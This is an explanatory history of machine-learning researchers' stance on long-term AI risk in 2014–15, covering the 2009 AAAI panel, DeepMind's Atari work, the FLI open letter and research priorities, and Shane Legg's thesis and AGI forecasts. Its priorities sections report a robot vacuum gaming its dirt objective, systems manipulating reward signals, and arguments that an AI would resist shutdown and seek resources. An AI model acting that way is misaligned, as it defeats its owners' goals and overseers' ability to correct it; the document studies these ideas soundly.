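# Machine-learning researchers who endorsed concern about long-term AI risk in 2014 and 2015

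## What concern about long-term AI risk meant in 2014

Concern about long-term AI risk is the worry that artificial intelligence, once it matches or exceeds human ability, could do humanity irreversible harm. In 2014 the people who raised it publicly were mostly philosophers, physicists and entrepreneurs. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, mostly ignored or dismissed it. The charity evaluator GiveWell found in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) that mainstream computer scientists had paid the subject limited attention before 2015, apart from some discussions that GiveWell thought unconvincing.

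A few prominent researchers broke with their colleagues. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis had co-founded the London company DeepMind. Stuart Russell, at Berkeley, had co-written the field's standard textbook, and Murray Shanahan was professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit in Boston, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and many more researchers signed it. The phrase "concern about AI risk" covers several different beliefs among these researchers and the letter's signatories.

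### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. "Human-level AI" usually means the same thing. Survey questions at the time were often about "high-level machine intelligence", a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This is a little easier to achieve than AGI, so a predicted date for it is not quite a predicted date for AGI.

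Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at most cognitive tasks. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose its potential. A software fault that crashed every airliner in flight would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one.

Value alignment means making an AI system's objective match what people want. Robustness research is work on making systems behave as intended, including under error, attack or unfamiliar conditions. Researchers can work on both before superintelligence exists. For example, an engineer working to make a driverless car handle snow that was absent from its training data is doing robustness research, regardless of her views on long-term AI risk.

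### From the AAAI panel to the Atari paper

Concern about long-term AI risk is older than the field's name. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that we should at some stage expect machines to take control, and the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1959 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "explosion". Both appear in the timeline of early arguments in lukeprog's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012).

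In 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on long-term AI futures. Its terms of reference from AAAI included the prospect of machines reaching or surpassing human-level ability. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including mainstream researchers such as Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell and Oren Etzioni. They worked in three subgroups, on long-term outcomes, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law, and met at Asilomar in California at the end of February 2009.

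Horvitz and Selman, the panel's co-chairs, summarised its findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Overall the panelists were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on long-term outcomes suggested that researchers explain to the public how unlikely these were. But the panelists also agreed that more research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" would be valuable, and some wanted technical work on the intelligence explosion itself, starting with a better definition. They had chosen to meet at Asilomar partly because molecular biologists met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. The chairs said the comparison was limited, because the biologists faced a sudden new power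 over genetic material, while AI scientists openly found their own field's progress somewhat disappointing. Six panelists took the conclusions to the field's international conference that July, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

The disappointment did not last. In an undated set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman described a change of sentiment "5 years later" among "a good fraction of AI researchers". His main reason was that machine perception had finally begun to work. For decades researchers had built planning and reasoning programs that relied on something else to supply a description of the world, and nothing could until deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. The usual landmark is 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published a network that sorted photographs into categories far better than its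 rivals. Selman pointed out that the core ideas dated from the mid-1980s and had lacked only computing power and data, by several orders of magnitude. He also said that nobody had predicted the advance and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. This is a reason to be less confident in the field's forecasts about itself, whether hopeful or dismissive.

In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Horvitz presented a new long-running Stanford study as a successor to the panel. The study's topics included loss of control of AI systems.

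In December 2013, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), by a DeepMind team that included Wierstra and Riedmiller, described a program that learned seven Atari video games from the screen image. The program beat earlier learning algorithms on six of the games and an expert human on three. Google bought DeepMind the next month. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) put the reported price between $400 million and $500 million, for a firm that advertised "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms" on its one-page website. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* mentioned an ethics board as part of the deal.

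The full Atari result appeared in *Nature* on 26 February 2015, with Legg and Hassabis among the authors. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Their program takes in the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and the changes in the score. For every joystick action available, a neural network outputs one number: its estimate of the total future score if the program takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The program picks the action with the highest number, apart from a share of random moves that let it stumble on things it has not tried. The correct value $Q^*$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ obeys

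$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

where $r$ is the immediate change in score (limited to between −1 and 1 during training), $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma = 0.99$ makes later points count slightly less. So the program can check each estimate one step later. If the estimate differs from the points just won plus 0.99 times the best estimate for the next situation, training adjusts the network to shrink the gap. Over millions of steps, credit for a point spreads back to the moves that set it up.

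Without changes, this procedure tends to become unstable, because consecutive screens are nearly identical and every adjustment to the network also shifts the target it is trained to match. Mnih and colleagues addressed the first problem by storing the latest million frames and training on random samples from them. They kept the target steadier by computing it with an older copy of the network, which they updated only periodically.

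The same algorithm, with the same settings, learned all 49 games. It outscored the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them and passed 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) singled out Breakout, where the program learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would knock out bricks from behind.

The program's generality lay in its learning method, since the team trained a separate network for each of the 49 games and each network learned only one. Each network had about 38 days' worth of play, while the human tester had about two hours of practice per game. The program also did badly on Montezuma's Revenge, which demands longer planning. The results were only suggestive evidence that human-level AI was decades away at most. They also came out some weeks after the open letter, so signers outside DeepMind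 who had followed the work in January probably had the seven-game version in mind.

### Bostrom's book and the public warnings

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people could destroy humanity without malice if it pursued a badly chosen goal. Brundage (2015), in an admiring review titled *Taking superintelligence seriously*, noted that discussion of the subject had until then appeared mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books. He thought Bostrom's book had refuted the "null hypothesis" that people could go on ignoring the risk, but had not settled whether an intelligence explosion would happen.

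The book's most famous reader was Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. In early August 2014, before the American edition was out, he posted that "we need to be super careful" with AI, as ABC News reported in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014). On 24 October he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", as reported in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He expected it to redesign itself at an ever increasing rate.

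Neither man did AI research, and many replies in the press listed things that current AI could not do. Brundage complained that these replies missed the point, since Bostrom's case allowed for decades of further work before any dangerous system existed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had warned of the risk for years, made a similar protest in November 2014. *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median answers gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Bostrom and MIRI's author both put more weight on later years. So in 2014 some of the most worried people expected human-level AI later than the typical expert in the survey did, and a researcher's forecast could be a very misleading guide to how worried he was.

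### Five claims inside one phrase

"Endorsed concern about AI risk" can mean assent to any of these:

1. Research on making AI do what people want is worth doing now.
2. Human-level AI is plausible within decades.
3. Superintelligence could follow.
4. It could cause catastrophe without malice.
5. Technical work on that danger should start now.

Some people held some of these claims without the others. Yoshua Bengio of Montréal, one of the founders of deep learning, signed the open letter. Brundage quotes him as suggesting that AI research might one day hit a wall of complexity, leaving computers with quicker access to knowledge than humans but no smarter. That view is compatible with human-level AI soon, but it casts doubt on claim 3. Claim 4 is often conditional, so a researcher may agree that a superintelligence could be deadly but give it almost no chance of existing. Claim 5 depends on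 how hard the problem is and how long the work would take, as well as on when advanced AI arrives. MIRI wanted an early start because it expected the work to take several decades. Someone with the same fears could answer that early work will be redundant, because the people alive when the danger is close will understand it better. GiveWell took that objection seriously but still favoured preparing.

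Members of the AAAI panel supported claim 1 but mostly doubted both the explosive version of claim 3 and large-scale loss of control. At least seven of the 25 members, including both chairs, later signed the open letter. Some had probably changed their views by then, as Selman's slides suggest he had, but a panelist whose views had not changed since 2009 could also have signed.

Dr Lind, a hypothetical signer, trains neural networks to read chest scans. Her network does well at the hospital that supplied its training data but badly at another with newer scanners, where its confidence scores are just as high. She wants money and students for that problem, and she sincerely signs the same letter as Shane Legg. She holds claim 1 but rejects claim 2, because she thinks nobody now alive will see human-level AI. She rejects claim 3 because she regards intelligence as a bundle of separate skills,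 with no general quantity that a machine could push far beyond the human range. She rejects claim 4 because she expects serious harms to come from careless or hostile people, or from faults that a hospital can notice and stop by switching the system off. She also sees no reason to spend a research budget on claim 5.

GiveWell had the same difficulty with the real signers, and said in August 2015 that it did not know how far they saw themselves as supporting research on loss of control. It argued that the letter was grounds for concern either way. If the signers meant to support such research, experts were taking the danger seriously. If they did not, GiveWell reasoned, they had signed without engaging with the question, and people well placed to examine the danger might be failing to do so. This second argument is weak because a signer like Dr Lind may have read Bostrom closely and found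 him unpersuasive, which a signature would not show.

### Public statements, private conversations and memories

A signature alone is not enough to place someone on this scale, and the other evidence varies in quality. A public statement from 2014 or 2015 has fixed wording and a date, and its author knew that colleagues would read it. But the author may also have tailored it to the audience, particularly if he or she represented a company.

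People can be franker in private. GiveWell's staff talked to Mitchell and Russell in February 2014 and to Dietterich in April, before most people had heard of Bostrom's book, so those conversations give some evidence of the three men's views before the publicity. But GiveWell labels its notes as non-verbatim summaries, and a summary can blur distinctions that matter here, such as the one between "could" and "will".

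Later recollections fill gaps that no other source can, but hindsight can distort them. Selman's slides are a mild example. He remembered the mood of 2008–09 as favouring careful study with "no high urgency for immediate action", though he also remembered that outside warnings had seemed too alarmist. The report that he and Horvitz wrote in 2009 was blunter. It recorded scepticism that the radical outcomes would happen at all, and a proposal to tell the public so. Within about five years, Selman, who had co-chaired the panel, had begun to remember a judgement that these outcomes were unlikely as a judgement that they were not urgent.

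## The January 2015 open letter and what its text commits a signer to

The open letter came out of another private meeting about the future of AI, which Horvitz and Selman helped to organise nearly six years after Asilomar. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held the meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, under the title "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the organisers and the programme. FLI, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge provided money and organisational help. Legg, Hassabis, Russell and Shanahan all sat on the eleven-member scientific committee, so it is unsurprising that they signed the letter. Signatures from people who had no part in the event are better evidence of views in the wider field.

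The programme had a three-hour session on each of four themes: the economic effects of AI, how and when human-level AI might arrive, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. The sessions on economics and law did not require a belief in AGI. On Sunday afternoon, Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke under the heading "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Legg and Shanahan then joined a panel with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI, and the computer scientist Vernor Vinge. In *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds*, McMillan (2015) found it remarkable that someone as famous as Musk was addressing a conference on a subject long left to obscure academics.

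FLI made the letter public, but it invited no reporters to the meeting and imposed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may not attribute anything they hear to the person who said it. Although the rule may have made people franker, it left almost nothing said at the meeting that can serve as evidence of what any one participant believed. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) put attendance at roughly 70 researchers, though the 79 people whom FLI names in the group photograph include investors, lawyers, economists and its own volunteers.

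The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, credited the first drafts of the letter and the attached research priorities to Russell, the MIT physicist and FLI president Max Tegmark, and its own researcher Daniel Dewey. Tegmark reportedly wanted to find common ground between people who disagreed about superintelligence. He seems to have succeeded, because people with opposite hopes for the letter were pleased with it. The institute was delighted that research it had been "pushing for so hard" was winning acceptance among AI researchers. Selman told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria about superintelligence and draw attention to nearer problems.

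### The fourteen sentences of the letter

The letter is fourteen sentences long, and the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) still carries its text. The first four sentences summarize the field's recent history. According to the letter, AI research had concentrated for about 20 years on agents, meaning systems that perceive an environment and act in it, and "intelligence" had meant roughly the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. The letter then lists recent successes such as speech recognition, machine translation and walking robots. Hardly anyone in the field would have objected to any of this.

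The letter's next four sentences are about the future. Once a technique is worth money, small improvements attract more investment. There is "a broad consensus" that AI research is progressing steadily and that its effect on society will probably grow. The benefits could be huge and might include an end to disease and poverty, so it is important to learn how to get them "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

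None of this amounts to claim 2, that human-level AI is plausible within decades. Steady progress is compatible with human-level AI in 2040, in 2300 or never, and the letter contains no date and no mention of human-level AI. Its closest statement to claim 3, that superintelligence could follow, is that nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI tools magnify human intelligence. Search engines arguably magnify human intelligence already, which is quite different from surpassing it. The phrase "potential pitfalls" does not commit a signer to claim 4, catastrophe without malice, because it could cover unemployment, a car crash or human extinction. The letter does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction".

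The recommendation comes in the third paragraph. The signers want more research to ensure that increasingly capable systems are robust and beneficial, and they add that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The two camps could read this sentence differently. Someone persuaded by Bostrom would see the whole problem of value alignment in it, because "increasingly capable" has no upper limit and a superintelligence that did not do what people wanted might wipe them out. Someone who thought superintelligence was a fantasy would see an ordinary requirement for any commercial machine. Both readings are correct, because the sentence applies to AI systems at every level of ability and leaves open how capable they will become and how bad a failure would be.

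Still, the letter does commit a signer to something. Its drafters observed that AI research had so far concentrated on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose", and they described paying attention to how people use those techniques as "a significant expansion of the field". A signer agrees that a system's purpose is also the researcher's concern. In 2015 a machine-learning researcher could reasonably have disagreed, on the grounds that her job was to make classifiers accurate and that the customer or Parliament should decide what a system was for. A signer also accepts, in the last sentence, that the research is timely and that there are concrete directions to pursue today. This is claim 1 in full. Claim 5 would require the same urgency about catastrophe from advanced AI in particular, which the letter does not address. Dr Lind, the hypothetical radiology researcher, could honestly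 endorse all fourteen sentences.

### The priorities document

The attached document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), is much longer and bolder than the letter. It is divided into short-term and long-term research. The short-term part opens with economics: which jobs machines will take over and in what order, whether a basic income would help, and whether GDP still measures anything useful in a heavily automated economy. It then covers law and ethics, including privacy and the liability of carmakers. The drafters joked that manufacturers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes if driverless cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States.

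The document's technical core has four headings. Verification means proving that a system has formal properties, and validity means checking that those properties were the right ones to demand. Security covers tampering by outsiders, and control covers people's ability to correct a system once it is running. The document combines the first two in proofs about AI systems of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\varphi$, then the behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$". Such a proof can be correct and still worthless, either because $\varphi$ is false in the real world or because $\psi$ poorly describes what people wanted.

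The example is a robot vacuum cleaner from Russell and Norvig's textbook. Its owner asks it to collect as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container. If there are 50 grams of dirt on the floor, cleaning it once collects 50 grams, but the robot can collect another 50 each time it empties the container onto the carpet and cleans again, until the battery runs out. It meets its requirement better than a robot that cleans the floor once and stops, but it leaves the floor dirty. The owner should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can catch this kind of error, because what the owner really wanted has no formal definition against which to check $\psi$.

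The long-term part covers systems that learn with human-like breadth and surpass people at most cognitive tasks. It has the same four headings and covers what changes for such systems under each.

Verification becomes harder if a system can rewrite itself. A cautious system might require a proof that its improved version is safe before switching to it. But if the new version reasons by the same formal rules as the old one, the old version has to show that whatever those rules prove can be trusted, and Gödel showed that a consistent and sufficiently strong set of rules cannot prove its own consistency. The obvious method therefore fails, and the drafters did not know whether another would work.

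Under validity, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* raises the concern that nobody can write down human preferences across all of life. It notes that even the body of law, which people have spent centuries writing down, relies on humans to interpret it flexibly. Rewarding good behaviour is also difficult, because a sufficiently capable system might learn to manipulate the reward signal directly. One possible remedy is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system infers people's goals from their behaviour.

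The security topics include "containers" for systems that might misbehave if released. The control topics come closest to claim 4. The document introduces two arguments here with "It has been argued that". The first is that a system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it cannot complete the task once it is off. This does not require the system to hate its operators or to want to survive for its own sake. The second is that such a system has a reason to acquire information, resources and freedom of action, because they are useful for nearly any task. The document then proposes research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist shutdown or modification.

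The case for starting this research now rests on an analogy with home insurance. People insure their homes although a fire is unlikely, and a modest amount of research is likewise justified if the chance of building such systems in the foreseeable future is more than negligible. The drafters say few researchers would claim with great confidence that the chance is negligible, since confident scientists have been badly wrong before. Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and the British Astronomer Royal called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956.

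The analogy is weaker than it looks. Let $p$ be the probability that such systems arrive, $d$ the probability of disaster if they arrive and nobody has prepared, $L$ the size of the loss, $r$ the share of the danger that research started today would remove, and $C$ the cost of that research. On a simple expected-value view the research is worth paying for if

$$p\,d\,r\,L > C$$

The document argues directly only for $p$. The section on control gives some reason to think that $d$ is not tiny. The document has almost nothing on $r$, which is what people doubt when they say that early work will be redundant. Research may fail, whereas an insurance policy pays out by contract. The examples of Rutherford and the Astronomer Royal are also selective, since both men were too pessimistic about a technology, and AI researchers had a long history of being too optimistic. The examples do support wide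 uncertainty about $p$, which is all the drafters strictly needed them to show.

The last paragraph of the long-term section is about superintelligence. In it the drafters quoted the AAAI panel of 2008–09, including its "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, and then Horvitz's description of the Stanford study. The document's only reference to a threat to humanity is in the Horvitz quotation, where Horvitz framed the matter as questions for study. The drafters added that work in this area could "extend or critique" what MIRI had begun. So even here they recommended finding out whether the danger was real and took no position on the answer.

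### Whether signers endorsed the long-term section

The letter mentions the research priorities document in one sentence, as giving many examples of the research the signers recommend. The drafters evidently took the signatures as support for the whole document. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a later version of it, describes the signatures as "in support of the research priorities outlined here".

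Someone who recommends a type of research and accepts a list of examples does not necessarily endorse each example, especially when the list covers topics as different as minimum wages and Gödel's work. The long-term section is also conditional. It begins with "If there is a non-negligible probability", so a signer who thought the probability negligible could accept all of its reasoning while rejecting its premise.

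The text was also still changing while people signed. The January version is marked "Last updated January 23, 2015", twelve days after the letter became public, so the first signers had an earlier draft. In the later version, Russell and colleagues added a question about whether autonomous weapons would suit oppressors and terrorists, added a paragraph objecting to the label "anti-AI", and dropped the phrase "aligned with human interests" from the conclusion. These changes are small, but people cannot have endorsed wording that was added after they signed.

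A signer did implicitly accept that the long-term topics were respectable enough to appear in a list under his or her name. In 2015 that mattered to the people who worked on them. The references in the later version include six MIRI technical reports alongside standard work in control theory and software verification. A researcher who found MIRI's work embarrassing had a reason not to sign. But accepting a topic as respectable is a much weaker commitment than believing claim 4 or claim 5. Selman, who gave feedback on the document, told Popular Science that superintelligence was a problem for "a few people" to define, and he compared it to physicists calculating the effects of some cosmic cataclysm.

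### From 70 signatures to 11,251

Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced the letter for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) on 11 January. (FLI's website now dates it 28 October 2015, which cannot be right.) On the same day, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 AI scientists and AI safety researchers among the signers. The number soon passed 1,000, according to CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, and the Future of Humanity Institute reported more than 5,000 in a notice that also mentioned a large gift Musk made on 15 January. AAAI's quarterly *AI Magazine* gave "nearly 7,000" when it reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) in its winter issue. FLI's page now gives "over 8,000" in the text, which is presumably out of date, and 11,251 on the counter.

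The large totals are nearly useless as a measure of opinion in machine learning. The magazine's editor noted that the signers included many AAAI Fellows, but also people who described themselves as artists, filmmakers, futurists and health-care professionals. The early names are more informative. The magazine printed 112 "earliest signatories", of whom 64 are also in the group photograph from San Juan. Only a little over 70 people had signed by 11 January, so most of them had probably been at the conference. At least two people in the photograph, the economists Robin Hanson and Andrew McAfee, are not among the 112, though either may have signed later.

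A high position on the list does not show that someone signed early. The editor says the names appear in order and as people signed, but this cannot mean strict order of signing, because Tegmark, who helped draft the letter, is 100th, and colleagues from the same company or institute tend to be listed together.

Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the three most famous names in deep learning, are 11th, 12th and 13th in the magazine's list of 112. None of them has an entry among the participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). CSER did not name them on 11 January either, although it named much less famous Google employees and Hinton worked for Google. They probably missed the conference and signed once the letter was public. If so, they responded to the text itself and not to three days of conversation with Bostrom and Russell, which makes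 it harder to read anything beyond the text into their signatures. Jen-Hsun Huang, the chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, is on FLI's list of prominent signers but not on the magazine's, so he was probably added later still.

### How the press read the letter

Journalists were less cautious than the drafters. CIO ran its report under a subheading saying that the letter addressed worries about AI "developing beyond human control". According to Popular Science, other outlets presented it as a call to protect humanity from machines and to rein in AI research. The signers do not ask anyone to slow AI research, and they list the eradication of disease among the things it might achieve.

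The magazine's writer was furious and singled out the BBC and the technology site CNET, whose reporters had quoted none of the people who worked on the letter and had used old remarks by Musk and Hawking instead. He called the letter "bloodless" and wrote that journalists who saw a doomsday warning in it were lying to their readers. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, told him that the coverage alarmed her and that FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build beneficial machines.

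The writer was right about the letter, but he went too far in treating superintelligence as a subject reporters had more or less invented. The conference had given it a session, and the priorities document has pages on systems that resist shutdown. He soon conceded part of this in an update, added after Musk announced his gift, which admitted that he had underplayed FLI's interest in immediate action on superintelligence.

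The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave an account of the signers' motives that falls between these readings. *The future of artificial intelligence*, an FLI essay of 1 February 2015, combined great optimism about the technology with a warning that "We can't assume we'll get it right by default", and attributed that outlook to the researchers who signed. The essay is good evidence of what FLI thought, but FLI could not have known the motives of several thousand strangers.

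### Musk's $10 million and the grants

On 15 January Musk promised $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, with FLI to distribute the money. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, described the grants as a way of carrying out what the letter called for. In the video announcing the gift, which Popular Science quoted, Musk said that one could construct scenarios in which human civilisation does not recover. So the programme's main donor plainly held claim 4, which the letter does not address.

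GiveWell estimated that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each spent about $1 million a year, so Musk's gift was worth about five years of their combined budgets. GiveWell described the gift's purpose as supporting researchers who worked on potential future risks from advanced AI, but FLI funded a broader range of work. Galef (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, announced that applications would open on 22 January to AI researchers and to people working on AI in economics, law, ethics and policy. The priorities document covers the same subjects, including those in its short-term section. In July FLI announced its first awards, about $7 million for 37 projects. Some recipients studied how machines could learn human preferences from behaviour, or how to keep a superintelligent system's goals in line with human ones. Others worked on the economics of automation or on keeping weapons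 under human control. As with signing the letter, a researcher could therefore accept Musk's money without sharing his fears.

In July 2015 FLI published a second open letter, on autonomous weapons, which is easy to confuse with the first. Its signers called for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets beyond meaningful human control. In the January document, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had only raised questions about such weapons, including whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to ban it and whether a ban could be enforced. The two letters also concern different dangers. The January signers wanted AI systems to do what people want, while the July signers feared autonomous weapons because such weapons may do exactly what their owners want.

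## Shane Legg: dated forecasts and an explicit warning

Shane Legg had published dates for human-level AI, and had written about superintelligence and human extinction, years before he signed the letter, which mentions none of these. In his doctoral thesis at the University of Lugano, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Legg used a mathematical definition of intelligence to study machines far more capable than people, and ended by arguing that the world should start preparing for them. He wrote that the topic was "almost taboo" among researchers because they thought it belonged in science fiction.

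### A scale with no human ceiling

An IQ score compares a person with other people. Psychologists set the average at 100 and, in the United States, usually set the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 130 is better than about 98% of the comparison group. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, pointed out that a relative score does not work for machines, because some machines might perform many orders of magnitude better than others and the comparison group would change with every advance in technology. They wanted an absolute measure, and Legg devised the formula for one by building on Hutter's earlier theory.

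They started from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula turns this into a number for any agent $\pi$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The agent is any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing keys. An environment $\mu$, such as a maze or a board game, gives the agent an observation and a reward after each action. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter admitted only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is always between 0 and 1. The set $E$ contains every environment of this kind that a computer program can describe, including those with an element of chance.

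Because $E$ is infinite, a plain average over it is impossible, so some environments must count for more than others. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. This builds in Occam's razor, the rule that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Most people shown the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 predict 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits all four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns will score better on average.

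In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which wins half the time. But if each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81% of the time, and a player who notices this will do far better than one who keeps guessing one head. The formula gives higher scores to agents that learn in this way across all environments.

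Specialized systems score very low on this measure. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played chess superbly but was useless in every other environment. If the shortest description of chess took 500 bits, a perfect record at chess would add at most $2^{-500}$ to its score. Legg and Hutter ranked it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned the most reward after each observation. An agent that looks two steps ahead usually does better than the crude program. In their playground example, climbing a slide earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns more than five times as much as resting at the bottom for both turns. The crude program considers only the next reward, so it climbs only when it makes a random move.

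AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward over all possible futures. Nobody can build it, because no program can compute $K$ in general, and the rest of the calculation would take too long to be practical.

Humans have no special place on this scale. Legg and Hutter wondered whether a human's score was "not that high compared to some machine learning algorithms", since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, and said that only experiments could settle it. After working with this theory for four years, Legg probably found it odd that colleagues treated human intelligence as a natural limit. He observed in the thesis that machines already lift more and travel faster than any animal, and asked why intelligence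 should be different. He also gave physical reasons. A brain runs on about 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time drew 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much. Signals in a microchip travel about 4 million times faster than signals along an axon, the fibre that links neurons, though he granted that some would dispute this comparison.

However, a scale with room above humans does not show that anyone can build a machine that reaches the upper part. AIXI assumes infinite computing power, and Legg's own results in the thesis limit what real programs can do. Very general prediction methods have to be complex, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what can be proved about some of them. The formula also would not persuade the hypothetical Dr Lind, who regards intelligence as a bundle of separate skills. A weighted sum can combine any skills into one number, but it does not show that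 they rise together or that a machine could raise them all far beyond the human range.

### The warning at the end of the thesis

In the last chapter of the thesis, Legg sketched several ways someone might build a superintelligent machine. Researchers could find a version of AIXI that runs on a real computer, simulate a brain, or evolve programs and use his intelligence measure to choose which ones survive. He roughly estimated that simulating a brain would take $10^{16}$ operations a second, because the human cortex has about $10^{14}$ synapses (the connections between neurons) and neurons fire about 100 times a second. The fastest computer in 2008 could perform $10^{15}$. He thought that if his estimate was a hundred times too low, the necessary computers would arrive about ten years later.

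Legg argued that nobody could be confident all of these methods would fail, though he did not predict that any would work. He thought success would matter so much that even a small probability of it justified preparation. "We need to be seriously working on these things now", he wrote. He argued that waiting until such machines looked imminent would leave too little time to think, because societies have often taken centuries to settle even simple moral questions.

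That is close to claim 5, that technical work on the danger should start now, and Legg wrote it in his doctoral thesis almost seven years before the open letter. His argument has the same form as the home-insurance analogy in the priorities document, and some of the same gaps. Legg gave many reasons why superintelligence might arrive and why it would matter, but he wrote little about the chance of disaster. He thought that intelligence brings power, that power "amplifies intention", and that the result could be unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". He did not explain in detail how a machine would acquire harmful goals, or how much early research would help. He referred readers to the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, for that, and noted that none of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings for it had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals.

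### Putting a date on it

Legg had been forecasting since about 1999 that human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. He made the forecast more precise in a blog post of 7 December 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg 2009), while he was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London. He gave 2025 as the most likely year, 2028 as the average, and a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

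His argument covered both hardware and algorithms. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach $10^{18}$ operations a second by 2020 and $10^{20}$ before 2030, so he concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle. On algorithms, he said he had encountered far more neuroscience that year than ever before, and that what he learned resembled "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". Neuroscientists told him that they already had a good idea of how reinforcement learning works in the brain. They understood the cortex much less well, but he guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would have methods powerful enough to do its job. He listed deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning, as the first candidate. He was right about the general direction, although the photograph-sorting network that succeeded almost three years later, in 2012, was of a different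 type.

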